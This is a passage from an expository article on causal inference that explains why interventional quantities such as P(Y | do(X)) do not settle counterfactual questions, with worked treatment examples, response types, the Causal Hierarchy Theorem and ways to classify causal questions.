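# Interventional and counterfactual queries: why P(Y | do(X)) does not say what would have happened

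## Causal models and the three kinds of question

Causal inference is the study of the effects of actions. It deals with two kinds of query that people often confuse. An interventional query asks how outcomes would be distributed if someone imposed an action on a whole population. Statisticians write the answer as P(Y | do(X)), where X is the action and Y the outcome. A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in a case already observed if the action had been different. Even exact knowledge of P(Y | do(X)) is generally not enough to answer a counterfactual query.

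A bet on a coin separates the two. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, take the example from an earlier textbook: someone offers a player $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. Before the toss, guessing tails wins with probability 1/2, and so does guessing heads, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. After the toss the player knows that the coin landed tails and that guessing tails would have won. The counterfactual effect, for this player on this toss, is $10,000. Both figures are correct. The lost bet carries information about how the coin fell, which nobody had when the player chose, and only the counterfactual query makes use of it. (It also takes for granted that a different guess would not have changed the toss.)

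### A model of treatment and recovery

The structural causal model is the standard tool for making this exact. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: a set of background factors U, whose values come from outside the model; a set of variables that the model explains; an equation for each of these variables, which computes its value from its direct causes and background factors; and a probability distribution over U. All the randomness in the model comes from U. If the equations are not circular, every variable has exactly one value once U takes a particular value u. In the model, a case, meaning one patient, one coin toss or one run of a machine, is therefore one setting of the background factors.

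One of their examples has just two explained variables. X is 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not; Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The background factors U1 and U2 behave like two independent fair coins, and the equations are:

X ← 1 if U1 = U2, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U1 = 1, or if X = 1 and U2 = 1; otherwise 0

U1 can represent a patient's ability to recover without the drug, and U2 the patient's ability to respond to it. The arrow in each line represents a mechanism that produces the value on the left from those on the right, so changing X can change Y, but changing Y has no effect on X.

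An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. It leaves the equation for Y and the distribution of U unchanged. The counterfactual outcome Y_x is the value Y takes in a given case when the altered equations are solved with that case's own background factors. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this approach, derives the rest of the theory from this definition, which he calls the "First Law of Causal Inference" in an interview in *Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2022).

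Four equally likely settings of U give four kinds of patient:

| U1 | U2 | X (treated?) | Y (recovered?) | Y_0 (if untreated) | Y_1 (if treated) | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | helped |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |

In every row, the actual outcome Y equals Y_1 if the patient received treatment and Y_0 if not. This consistency rule is the only link between counterfactual outcomes and anything a doctor can record. The doctor cannot observe the other outcome in each pair.

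### Seeing, doing and imagining

This table gives three different probabilities. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the recovery rate among patients who in fact received treatment. Those patients are in the top and bottom rows, and one of the two recovers, so the rate is 1/2. The rate among untreated patients is also 1/2, so an observer would see no connection between treatment and recovery.

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the recovery rate if everyone receives treatment. The Y_1 column, taken over all four rows, gives 3/4. If nobody receives treatment, the rate is 1/2. The treatment therefore works, but the observed figures don't show this because the only kind of patient who would benefit does not receive it. This is an example of confounding, in which the same background factors influence both who receives the treatment and who recovers.

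P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) is the probability that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment. Only the second row fits what happened, and Y_1 is 1 in that row, so the probability is 1. For a treated patient who did not recover, the top row gives a probability of 0 that the patient would have recovered without treatment.

The three quantities can also support opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. In their imagined population, only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and physicians usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But giving it to everyone would result in 25% survival, and giving it to no one would result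 in 40%. Survival is higher among those who take the drug because most of them are resistant.

Neither pair of figures shows whether the drug would have saved an untreated patient who died. In the model, the probability that it would have is about 2%. Among untreated patients who lived, nearly 90% would have died had they taken the drug. An official who saw only the interventional figures would be right to reject the drug as a policy for all, and might also suspect the physicians who prescribe it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude instead that the physicians were choosing well for each patient.

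Pearl arranges these questions in a causal hierarchy with three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates them with everyday examples. What does a symptom tell me about a disease? If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, since an interventional probability is the probability of Y_x with no condition on what actually happened, and an observational probability is the case with no intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the level above. For example, sales records at the old price do not show what customers would do if a shop doubled it, and a drug trial cannot be rerun on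 the same subjects to see what would have happened without the drug.

### Response types and identifiability

The last column of the table sorts patients by how they would respond to each action. With a yes/no action and a yes/no outcome, there are four response types. An "always" patient recovers with or without treatment, a "never" patient recovers in neither case, a "helped" patient recovers only with treatment, and a "harmed" patient recovers only without it. However complicated the background factors are, they matter for the effect of X on Y in a single case only through the patient's response type.

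The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced the classification in 1986. Because their outcome was a disease, they called the types doomed, causative, preventive and immune. Pearl remarks that the proportions are hard to assess because individuals are not labelled by type. A treated patient who recovers may be "always" or "helped", and we cannot tell which from the patient's record.

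Each interventional quantity is a sum of the shares of two types. The recovery rate under do(X = 1) is the share of "always" plus the share of "helped", and under do(X = 0) it is the share of "always" plus the share of "harmed". An untreated patient who did not recover must be "never" or "helped", and the counterfactual query is about the probability of "helped" alone. In the coin bet, if the action is guessing tails instead of heads, half of all tosses are "helped" and half are "harmed", so the average effect is zero even though the guess makes a difference on every toss.

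*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, an epidemiology paper, describes a limit of response types, which is that they record a person's disease status only at the end of a period of observation. Suppose an exposure completes the set of causes that makes someone ill, but other causes would otherwise have made the same person ill a month later. By the end of the year the person is ill with or without the exposure and so counts as "doomed", even though the exposure produced the illness. Comparing Y_0 with Y_1 shows whether the outcome depended on the action, but not which process produced it.

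These quantities can be learned from data only if they are identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions fix their values uniquely. Any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data must then give the same values. This fails in the treatment example. In a rival model where X copies U1 and Y copies U2, treatment has no effect on anybody, yet each combination of treatment and recovery still occurs in a quarter of patients. Records of treatment and recovery are therefore equally compatible with a recovery rate under do(X = 1) of 1/2 and of 3/4. More records would not help, because both models generate the same distribution of treatment and recovery.

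A randomised trial would distinguish between these two models. The experimenter actually carries out the intervention by setting X with a coin flip instead of leaving the choice to physicians. The recovery rates in the two arms then estimate P(Y | do(X = 1)) and P(Y | do(X = 0)). Alternatively, an investigator who knows enough about how physicians choose X could correct the observational figures. Both methods require something beyond the original records, either new data or an assumption.

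### Two versions of the same case

It is tempting to write the counterfactual query with the do-operator and let the observed facts stand as further conditions:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), X = 0, Y = 0)

This expression does not work because every variable in a do-expression, including those in the conditions, takes the value it has after the intervention. Once do(X = 1) has set X to 1, X = 0 has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Dropping X = 0 does not solve the problem, because Y would still have to stand for both the outcome that occurred and the outcome under treatment, which would require it to be 0 and 1 at once.

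The query is difficult because it involves two versions of one patient. In the actual version, X and Y were both 0, while in the imagined version X is 1 and the outcome is unknown. Y is the outcome in the actual version and Y_1 is the outcome in the imagined one, so P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) contains no contradiction. It equals P(Y_1 = 1, X = 0, Y = 0) divided by P(X = 0, Y = 0). The denominator is an ordinary observed frequency. The numerator is the joint probability of events from two different versions of the model, which cannot be expressed at the interventional level of the hierarchy because each probability at that level refers to only one version.

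The versions share the same background factors, u. The actual outcome is therefore evidence about u, which in turn determines the imagined outcome, and the three-step calculation that Pearl's theory prescribes is based on this link. Without it, the query would be a forecast about some other patient. Nobody can directly sample pairs of actual and imagined outcomes. As Bareinboim and colleagues put it, the patients in question have died, and no one can revive them to try the other treatment.

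Writers often use "counterfactual" for any quantity with a subscript, which can obscure the difference between interventional and counterfactual questions. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, distinguishes prospective expressions from retrospective ones. Prospective expressions, such as P(Y_1 = 1), are interventional probabilities in different notation, and an experiment can in principle measure them. Retrospective expressions combine different versions of a case, and experiments may or may not be able to settle them. Wang and colleagues prefer the term "potential outcomes" for Y_0 and Y_1 together. One becomes factual and the other counterfactual only after treatment.

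### Where the ideas come from

The notation is older than the theory of causal models. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman, writing in Polish about field trials, gave each plot of land a potential yield for every crop variety, although a plot can grow only one variety at a time. Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed published the essay in English in 1990 as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman's formula for the uncertainty of a comparison between two varieties included the correlation between their potential yields on the same plot. Nobody can estimate that correlation directly, so Neyman advised setting it to 1, at the risk of overstating the uncertainty. Such a cautious guess is adequate for comparing averages, but the answer to a counterfactual query depends on the link between the two potential outcomes, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason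 why even randomised experiments may fail to answer one.

Donald Rubin applied Neyman's notation to observational studies in 1974. No one ever sees both outcomes for the same individual, and in 1986 Paul Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

Philosophers approached counterfactuals through language. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. Critics asked what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where someone had disconnected the switch and nothing followed is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl answers that disconnecting the switch is an additional change, which pressing the button does not require. His method replaces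 one equation and leaves every other mechanism alone, so it does not need to start from a notion of similarity. Pearl also shows that the method can be read as a version of Lewis's, with similarity defined by shared history.

The equations come from genetics and economics. Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causal paths around 1920, Trygve Haavelmo gave economic equations an explicitly causal reading in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simulated interventions in 1960 by "wiping out" equations. In 1994, Pearl and Alexander Balke turned this into a method for computing counterfactuals.

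Pearl regards the potential-outcome and structural approaches as logically equivalent, so that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. Researchers still disagree, however, about which assumptions are legitimate. According to Pearl, Robins doubted that assumptions linking outcomes across different versions of a case were scientifically meaningful, because no experiment can check them. Philip Dawid went further and built a theory of causal decisions that doesn't use counterfactual outcomes. Pearl replies that people constantly rely on such assumptions and that science need not forbid them.

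## Why experiments leave the individual case open

The doubts that Robins and Dawid raised have a mathematical basis. Two models of a treatment can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still imply opposite conclusions about what would have happened to a particular patient.

### Two models with the same trial results

In both models, an experimenter assigns the treatment X by flipping a fair coin. U is a second fair coin, independent of the first, and stands for everything else about the patient that affects recovery. Y again stands for recovery, and only its equation differs:

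Model A: Y ← U

Model B: Y ← X XOR U

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In model A the treatment does nothing. In model B, patients with U = 0 recover only with the treatment, and patients with U = 1 recover only without it. This might happen with a drug that cures people with one version of a gene and blocks natural recovery in everyone else.

Model A gives four equally likely kinds of case:

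| X | U | Y | Y_0 | Y_1 | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |

So does model B:

| X | U | Y | Y_0 | Y_1 | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | helped |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | harmed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | helped |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | harmed |

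The X and Y columns hold the observational data. In both tables, each combination of treatment and recovery appears once, so it occurs in a quarter of patients. The Y_0 and Y_1 columns give the trial results. Each column contains two 1s in both tables, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) are both 1/2 whichever model is true. Setting Y instead of X would not distinguish the models, because Y has no effect on X in either one.

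A treated patient who did not recover is in the third row of model A, where Y_0 is 0, so the patient would not have recovered without the treatment either. In model B such a patient is in the fourth row, where Y_0 is 1, and would have recovered without the treatment. P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Bareinboim and colleagues, who adapt an equivalent pair of models from Pearl, point out that the blame for a patient's death can depend on this difference.

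If a fraction p of patients respond as in model B and the rest as in model A, the trial still gives 1/2 in both arms, and the probability that the patient would have recovered without treatment is p. Even a perfect trial is therefore compatible with any value of this probability from 0 to 1.

### Pairing the outcomes

An experiment shows each case under only one action. Suppose a randomised trial treats 100 patients, of whom 50 recover, and leaves another 100 untreated, of whom 50 also recover. To work out what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment, an investigator has to fill in an untreated outcome for each of them. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so about 50 of those missing outcomes should be recoveries, but the trial doesn't show which patients would have had them. The completed record fits model A if the recoveries are assigned to the 50 patients who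 recovered with treatment, and model B if they are assigned to the 50 who did not.

A small table makes the gap visible:

| | Y_1 = 0 | Y_1 = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_0 = 0 | never | helped | 1/2 |
| Y_0 = 1 | harmed | always | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals and leaves the four cells open. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, put this as a matter of counting. The four shares must add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, and the trial provides only two equations. The average effect of the treatment is a difference between two totals, so the pairing makes no difference to it. The share of patients whom the treatment helps is a single cell, and it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. (Neyman's unknown correlation between two yields on the same plot was the same missing information.)

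Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also describe a quantum method for getting a third equation. If X and Y are states of quantum systems, an experimenter can prepare X in a superposition of 0 and 1 and then measure X and Y together. The result depends on how the mechanism responds to both inputs. Combined with the two ordinary equations, it determines all four shares, which no number of ordinary queries to the same mechanism could do. Nobody can give a patient a superposition of drug and no drug, but the method helps to show that ordinary tests can't determine the shares because they put only one input through the mechanism at a time.

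Pairing is also a problem when outcomes are numerical. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial of different doses in which health scores at each dose follow a bell curve. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is poor for that dose. The trial does not determine what she would have scored at dose 6. If patients keep their rank from one dose to the other, she would again have been well below average, at about 6.9. If the ranks reverse, so that those who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, she would have scored about 12.6. Both models reproduce the trial results exactly, and so does a third in which the two scores are only loosely related and Alice's score at dose 6 could have taken a range of values.

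De Lara warns that analysts often model an outcome as an average for the dose plus an individual error term. This seemingly harmless simplification forces every patient to keep the same rank at every dose, so the answer to the question about Alice is assumed.

### Larger samples and finer subgroups

A larger trial does not help to choose between models A and B. Both models assign the same probability, (1/4)^n, to any ordered list of results from n patients. An investigator who began by thinking the two models equally likely would still think so after a million patients. Bareinboim and colleagues note that more computing power does not help either.

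Retesting the same patient without the drug next month would show what would have happened the first time only if all relevant background factors had stayed the same.

Dividing patients into subgroups can help, but only to the extent that the subgroups predict how individuals respond. Dividing by age would not help if age were unrelated to U, because every age group would have a recovery rate of 1/2 in both arms. Suppose instead that a blood test correctly indicates U in 90% of patients, and that a positive result indicates U = 1. If model A is true, 90% of positive patients recover with or without treatment. If model B is true, 10% recover with treatment and 90% without. Comparing the two arms among positive patients therefore distinguishes the models, which the overall recovery rates could not do.

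If the results match model B, the test also largely answers the question for some individuals. Only 10% of positive patients recover with treatment, so at most 10% can be "always". Since 90% recover without treatment, at least 80% must be "harmed". At least eight in nine of the treated positive patients who failed to recover would therefore have recovered without the drug. Among negative patients, 90% recover with treatment and 10% without. These figures are compatible with the drug having harmed all of the treated negative patients who failed to recover, or none of them. The results settle every individual case only in a subgroup where the outcome is certain under one of the actions. For outcomes on a scale, *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) examines what more can be learned from differences between subgroups when the outcome under each action is a smooth, reversible function of background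 factors.

The treatment a patient would choose is sometimes a useful marker of how they would respond to each option. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI physician. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. A randomised trial gives the opposite ranking, with about 94% survival under the doctor and 89% under the AI. But survival would rise from 80% to 85% if the patients who would choose the doctor saw the AI, and from 90% to 98% if those who would choose the AI saw the doctor. The best policy in this example is therefore to give everyone the physician they would not have chosen, which raises overall survival to 95%.

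Even this does not settle individual cases. Among patients who chose the doctor, 80% survived, and 85% would have survived with the AI. These rates are consistent with the AI saving anywhere from a quarter to all of the patients in this group who died.

### What a causal graph leaves out

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it, so model B has an arrow from X to Y and model A does not. An investigator who knew that there was no arrow could conclude that Y_0 and Y_1 are equal for every patient, which would answer the question. But the trial cannot justify leaving the arrow out, because model B also produces an average effect of zero.

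Even a graph that correctly includes the arrow does not show whether 1% of patients or all of them respond as in model B. For a treated patient who did not recover, the probability of recovery without treatment is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. The models that De Lara applies to Alice also share one graph, with an arrow from dose to health. Counterfactual answers depend on the form of the equation and the distribution of the background factors, but an arrow records only that one variable depends on another.

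Adding the results of every experiment to the causal graph still leaves open what would have happened in an individual case. A causal Bayesian network is a graph together with all the interventional distributions that fit it. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) points out that this definition does not constrain joint probabilities that involve the same case under different conditions.

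### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard shows that pairs like models A and B are typical. A model's counterfactual level collapses to its interventional level if every model that gives the same answers to all interventional questions also gives the same answers to all counterfactual ones. Ideal experiments can then answer every question about what would have happened. The theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one.

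A model's observational distribution never determines the effects of every intervention, because there is always another model with the same observational distribution and different effects for some intervention. Interventional distributions do determine every counterfactual in some models, but these exceptions have measure zero. As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, if someone picked a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over models, the probability of picking an exception would be 0.

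When a coin flip assigns the treatment, a model is defined by the shares of the four response types ("always", "never", "helped" and "harmed"). Each possible set of shares is a point in a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, with one corner for each type. The closer a point is to a corner, the larger the share of that type. Model A is halfway along the edge between "always" and "never", and model B is halfway along the opposite edge, between "helped" and "harmed". All the models on the straight line between them have the same trial results.

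A parallel line runs through every other point in the tetrahedron. Along each line, the trial results stay constant while the counterfactual answers change, unless the line touches the tetrahedron at only one point. These single points make up the four remaining edges, where the outcome is certain under at least one action. Because an edge has no volume, a point chosen at random from the whole tetrahedron has zero probability of landing on one.

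The proof works by exchanging the untreated outcomes of a small share of "always" patients in a model with those of an equal share of "never" patients. These "always" patients now recover only with treatment, so they become "helped". The "never" patients now recover only without it, so they become "harmed". The recovery rate in the untreated arm stays the same, because one group gains the recoveries that the other loses, and nothing in the treated arm changes. But the treatment would now help more patients.

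Bareinboim and colleagues prove that exchanges of this kind are possible in models with any finite number of variables, as long as the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship. They apply one to their model of the drug that helps only resistant patients. Moving a probability of 0.005 from each of two background settings to two new ones leaves every observational and interventional probability unchanged, but raises by 0.005 the probability that a patient would survive whether or not someone induced high blood pressure.

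The hierarchy theorem applies even to more powerful learning systems. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study causal models in which every equation is a neural network. They prove that such networks can represent any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, including all its counterfactual answers, but that the theorem still holds for them. Some network therefore gives the right counterfactual answers, but a network trained to match the experimental data perfectly can still give wrong ones.

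### Why experiments cannot confirm an exception

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that experiments cannot show that a particular system is one of these exceptions. Their version of the theorem replaces volume with closeness, where two models are close if their experimental results are similar.

They use a generous definition of verification. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of accepting it must approach 1 as data accumulate. If it is false, that probability must always stay below a fixed limit. The investigator may even draw a result from every conceivable experiment at each step. If a verifiable hypothesis is true of one set of experimental results, it must also be true of all sets that are close enough to it.

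Even a tiny failure rate prevents the collapse. Suppose that a drug has cured every patient who has taken it so far. If it really cures everyone, there are no "never" or "harmed" patients, and the untreated recovery rate determines the shares of the other two types. But if it fails in one patient in a billion, some counterfactual questions are open again. A single failure would refute the claim that the drug always works, but no number of successes can verify it, because they would also be compatible with a small enough failure rate.

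The exceptions form a "meager" set, which is a union of countably many pieces, each so thin that every region of the space has a smaller region containing none of that piece. Ibeling and Icard show that this remains true when the investigator knows the time order of all the variables, and that it extends to models with infinitely many variables. They also show that the gap affects quantities people care about, including the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred.

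If an assumption would let an investigator infer every counterfactual from observational and experimental data, no observation or experiment can verify it. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the mechanism works.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. "Almost all" refers to a mathematical space of models, not to how often each kind of system occurs in the world. Engineers deliberately build devices whose outcomes are certain, such as a light that is on exactly when its switch is on. In that case Y = X, and every case is "helped". Bareinboim and colleagues use this equation as their example of collapse, because any model that matches its experimental results must also match its counterfactual answers.

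An experiment can settle the individual case if the outcome is certain under at least one of the two conditions, treatment or no treatment. Suppose that everyone recovers with a treatment and 60% recover without it. Then 60% of patients would recover either way ("always") and 40% would recover only with the treatment ("helped"), so any untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with it. Where scientists know the equations, as in parts of physics and molecular biology, they can calculate counterfactual answers directly instead of inferring them from experiments.

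The theorem also compares each model with every other model that has the same variables. Assumptions that rule out enough of these alternatives can restore a unique answer. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) find assumptions, for two special classes of model, under which all the remaining models give the same answer to every causal question. *CAFE* (2026) gives conditions under which even a single case's counterfactual outcome is identifiable, in models where the observed values reveal that case's background factors. If the data leave several causal graphs possible, the result is a mixture of the answers from each graph, weighted by the graph's probability.

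Finally, although the theorem implies that experiments leave some counterfactual questions open, others can still be answered. In the example of the two physicians, nobody can observe how patients who chose the doctor would have fared with the AI, but their survival rate can be calculated. A quarter of patients choose the doctor and three quarters choose the AI. The trial gives the survival rate when everyone sees the AI, 88.75% before rounding, and ordinary records show that 90% of those who choose the AI survive. The survival rate with the AI for the remaining quarter must therefore be 85%, with no assumption about how each patient's outcome with the doctor relates to their outcome with the AI.

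## Telling which question is being asked and whether data can answer it

The example of the two physicians raises two questions about what would have happened, one about a group's survival rate and one about a particular patient. The data can answer only the first. An investigator therefore has to work out whether a question is interventional or counterfactual and, if it is counterfactual, whether the data can answer it anyway.

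### Why the word "would" settles nothing

Wang and colleagues associate interventional questions with what "would happen" and counterfactual questions with what "would have happened". *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (2020) contrasts what happens "in general" after an action with what would have happened given that something else actually occurred. Everyday speech does not follow either pattern reliably:

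| Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Would my headache go away if I took an aspirin? | Would my headache have gone away without the aspirin I took? |
| What would last year's pass rate have been if every pupil had had a tutor? | How many of the pupils who failed last year would have passed with a tutor? |
| How much would turnout rise if every voter got a reminder? | How many people will vote only because they got a reminder? |

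The question about last year's pass rate is in the past tense, but it covers all pupils, regardless of whether they had a tutor or passed. A trial of tutoring with similar pupils could answer it. The question beside it is about pupils who failed, and their failure is evidence about them.

The counterfactual question in the last row is about the future and does not contain "would". If a reminder brings 100 people to the polls and annoys 40 others into staying at home, turnout rises by 60. A trial can detect that rise, but it cannot show that 100 people vote only because of the reminder.

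### A procedure for classifying a question

It helps to write the question with subscripts first. This means naming the action, the outcome and every fact that the question takes as given, and noting the action under which each of them occurs. Three checks then classify it:

1. Does the question take as given something that happened after, or because of, a different action from the one it asks about?
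2. Does the answer depend on the joint distribution of outcomes under two actions, meaning how often each pair of outcomes occurs in the same case?
3. Does the question nest one imagined world in another?

The question is interventional if every answer is no and counterfactual if any answer is yes, although there is some disagreement about questions that take only a person's choice of treatment as given.

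The first check is whether the traits in the question date from before the treatment. Suppose a doctor asks what share of patients over 60 with high blood pressure would avoid a stroke if they took a certain drug. Their age and initial blood pressure are the same whether or not they take it. If Z stands for these prior traits, the answer is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), Z = z), which a trial can estimate from its patients with those traits. The difference between this rate and the rate without the drug in the same group is the conditional average treatment effect. Adding more prior traits makes the group smaller, but the question remains interventional.

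Suppose a patient took the drug, had lower blood pressure a month later and did not have a stroke. Would this patient have avoided a stroke without the drug? This question is counterfactual because it is about not taking the drug, but the lower blood pressure was observed after taking it. Looking at untreated patients with equally low blood pressure would not answer it, because they reached that level without the drug and may be healthier. Advice on how to reverse an automated decision can involve the same mistake. Facts that arise after an action do not make a question counterfactual if the question is about that same action. For example, the recovery rate among people who develop a rash when everyone takes a drug is interventional.

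The second check is whether results from two separate groups of people, one under each action, would be enough to answer the question. If so, the question does not depend on a joint distribution. Suppose three workers earn $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 a month without a training course and, in the same order, $2,000, $3,000 and $1,000 with it. Median earnings are $2,000 either way, and comparing two similar groups would show that the median does not change. But two of the workers gain $1,000 and the third loses $2,000, so the median gain is $1,000. To find that figure, an investigator would need to know what each worker would earn both with and without the course.

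*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example of a nested counterfactual. An audit team examines an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. A car's colour might affect the system's decision directly, and also through speed if pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in ways that change how fast it goes. To isolate the direct influence, the team asks how often cars would get a ticket if they were red but moved at the speed they would have had if they were blue. With Z for speed and Y for the ticket, this outcome is Y_(red, Z_blue). The speed comes from a world in which the car is blue, and the ticket from one in which it is red. The natural direct effect is the difference between this ticket rate and the rate if every car were blue.

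### Sorting questions by the information they require

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, give a similar rule for estimands, the quantities a study sets out to estimate. They classify an estimand as interventional if it depends only on the separate distribution of outcomes under each action, and as counterfactual if it depends on a joint distribution, nested outcomes or the outcomes of particular individuals.

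| Information required | Examples | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outcome distributions | average effect; average effect among people with given prior traits; difference between medians; average outcome at each dose | interventional |
| Joint or nested outcomes | share of people helped or harmed; probability of necessity; natural direct effect; effect among people who would survive under either treatment | counterfactual |
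| Individual outcomes | effect of a treatment on one particular person | counterfactual |

Each row requires more information than the one above it. In an example from Wu and Wang, two groups of patients both have a survival rate of 40% without treatment and 60% with it. The treatment saves 20% of the first group and harms nobody, while in the second it saves 50% and kills 30%. The average effect is the same, but a doctor might reasonably treat the two groups differently. Even these percentages do not show which patients the treatment would save.

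Answering questions about individuals also requires assuming that each person's outcome under each action is fixed rather than a matter of chance. Structural causal models include this assumption.

The controlled direct effect resembles the natural direct effect, but it is interventional. In the speeding example, it would compare red cars with blue cars, with every car held at a speed such as 60 km/h. It is interventional because both colour and speed are set from outside, in a single imagined world. Wu and Wang caution that this makes sense only if fixing the speed is a meaningful intervention, and that the result does not replace the natural effect, since it answers a different question.

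Another way to avoid nesting is to use separable effects, which involves splitting the action into components that work through different pathways and setting each one separately. For the speeding cameras, the components could be the colour that people on the road see and the colour that appears in the footage. The question is interventional if one can be changed without the other.

Measures of fairness fall into all three rows of the table. Counterfactual parity is interventional, despite its name. It requires that the rate of favourable decisions stay the same if everyone is given the same value of a protected attribute, such as gender, whichever value that is. Counterfactual fairness requires that no individual's decision would change if that person's attribute were different, so it depends on individual outcomes. Principal fairness compares decisions among people who have the same pair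 of potential outcomes, so it concerns a joint distribution.

### The effect on those who chose the treatment

The question of how people who chose a treatment would have fared without it is counterfactual in Pearl's notation, because it combines Y_0, an outcome without treatment, with the fact that X was 1. Wu and Wang classify it as interventional because answering it requires only the separate outcome distributions within the group that chose treatment. They point out that this difference is one of convention and does not affect whether data can answer the question.

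With two options, data can answer it by the same subtraction as in the example of the two physicians. The recovery rate if nobody received treatment has two parts:

P(Y_0 = 1) = P(Y_0 = 1, X = 0) + P(Y_0 = 1, X = 1)

People who went without treatment have already shown their untreated outcome, so the first part equals P(Y = 1, X = 0), which ordinary records supply. Subtracting it and dividing by the share of people who chose treatment gives:

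P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1) = [P(Y_0 = 1) - P(Y = 1, X = 0)] / P(X = 1)

Suppose a trial shows that 40% of a population would recover without treatment. When people choose for themselves, half choose treatment, and 10% of the whole population go without it and recover. The other 30% who would recover without treatment must be among those who chose it, so the share of that group who would have recovered without it is (0.4 - 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.6.

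So 60% of those who chose treatment would have recovered without it. The interventional answer is 40% because it averages this group with the people who declined treatment, 20% of whom recovered. If 70% of those who chose treatment recovered, the treatment raised their recovery rate by 10 percentage points. Comparing 70% with the interventional figure would overstate the gain as 30 points, and comparing it with the recovery rate of those who declined would overstate it as 50.

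The calculation assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population and that taking part in the trial does not change the outcome. The data provide a partial check of these assumptions. Here the untreated recovery rate in the trial must lie between 10% and 60%, since any other value would give a probability below 0 or above 1.

Subtraction is not enough when there are three or more options. If people can choose no treatment, drug A or drug B, the untreated recovery rates of those who chose A and those who chose B are two unknowns in a single equation. Even with two options, the formula does not give the probability of necessity, which depends on how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are paired.

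### Recording what people were about to choose

Some counterfactual probabilities can be measured directly instead, though researchers long assumed they could not. In their 2007 conference paper *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl observed that no experiment can both give the same person a treatment and withhold it. Raghavan and Bareinboim accept this but show that it rules out fewer experiments than people had thought.

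A counterfactual distribution is realizable if some sequence of physical actions would let an experimenter draw samples from it, which means measuring all of its variables on the same case. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means that the investigator can compute the distribution from other data. The main constraint on realizability is that a case can go through each mechanism only once, since retesting a person later in effect tests a new case.

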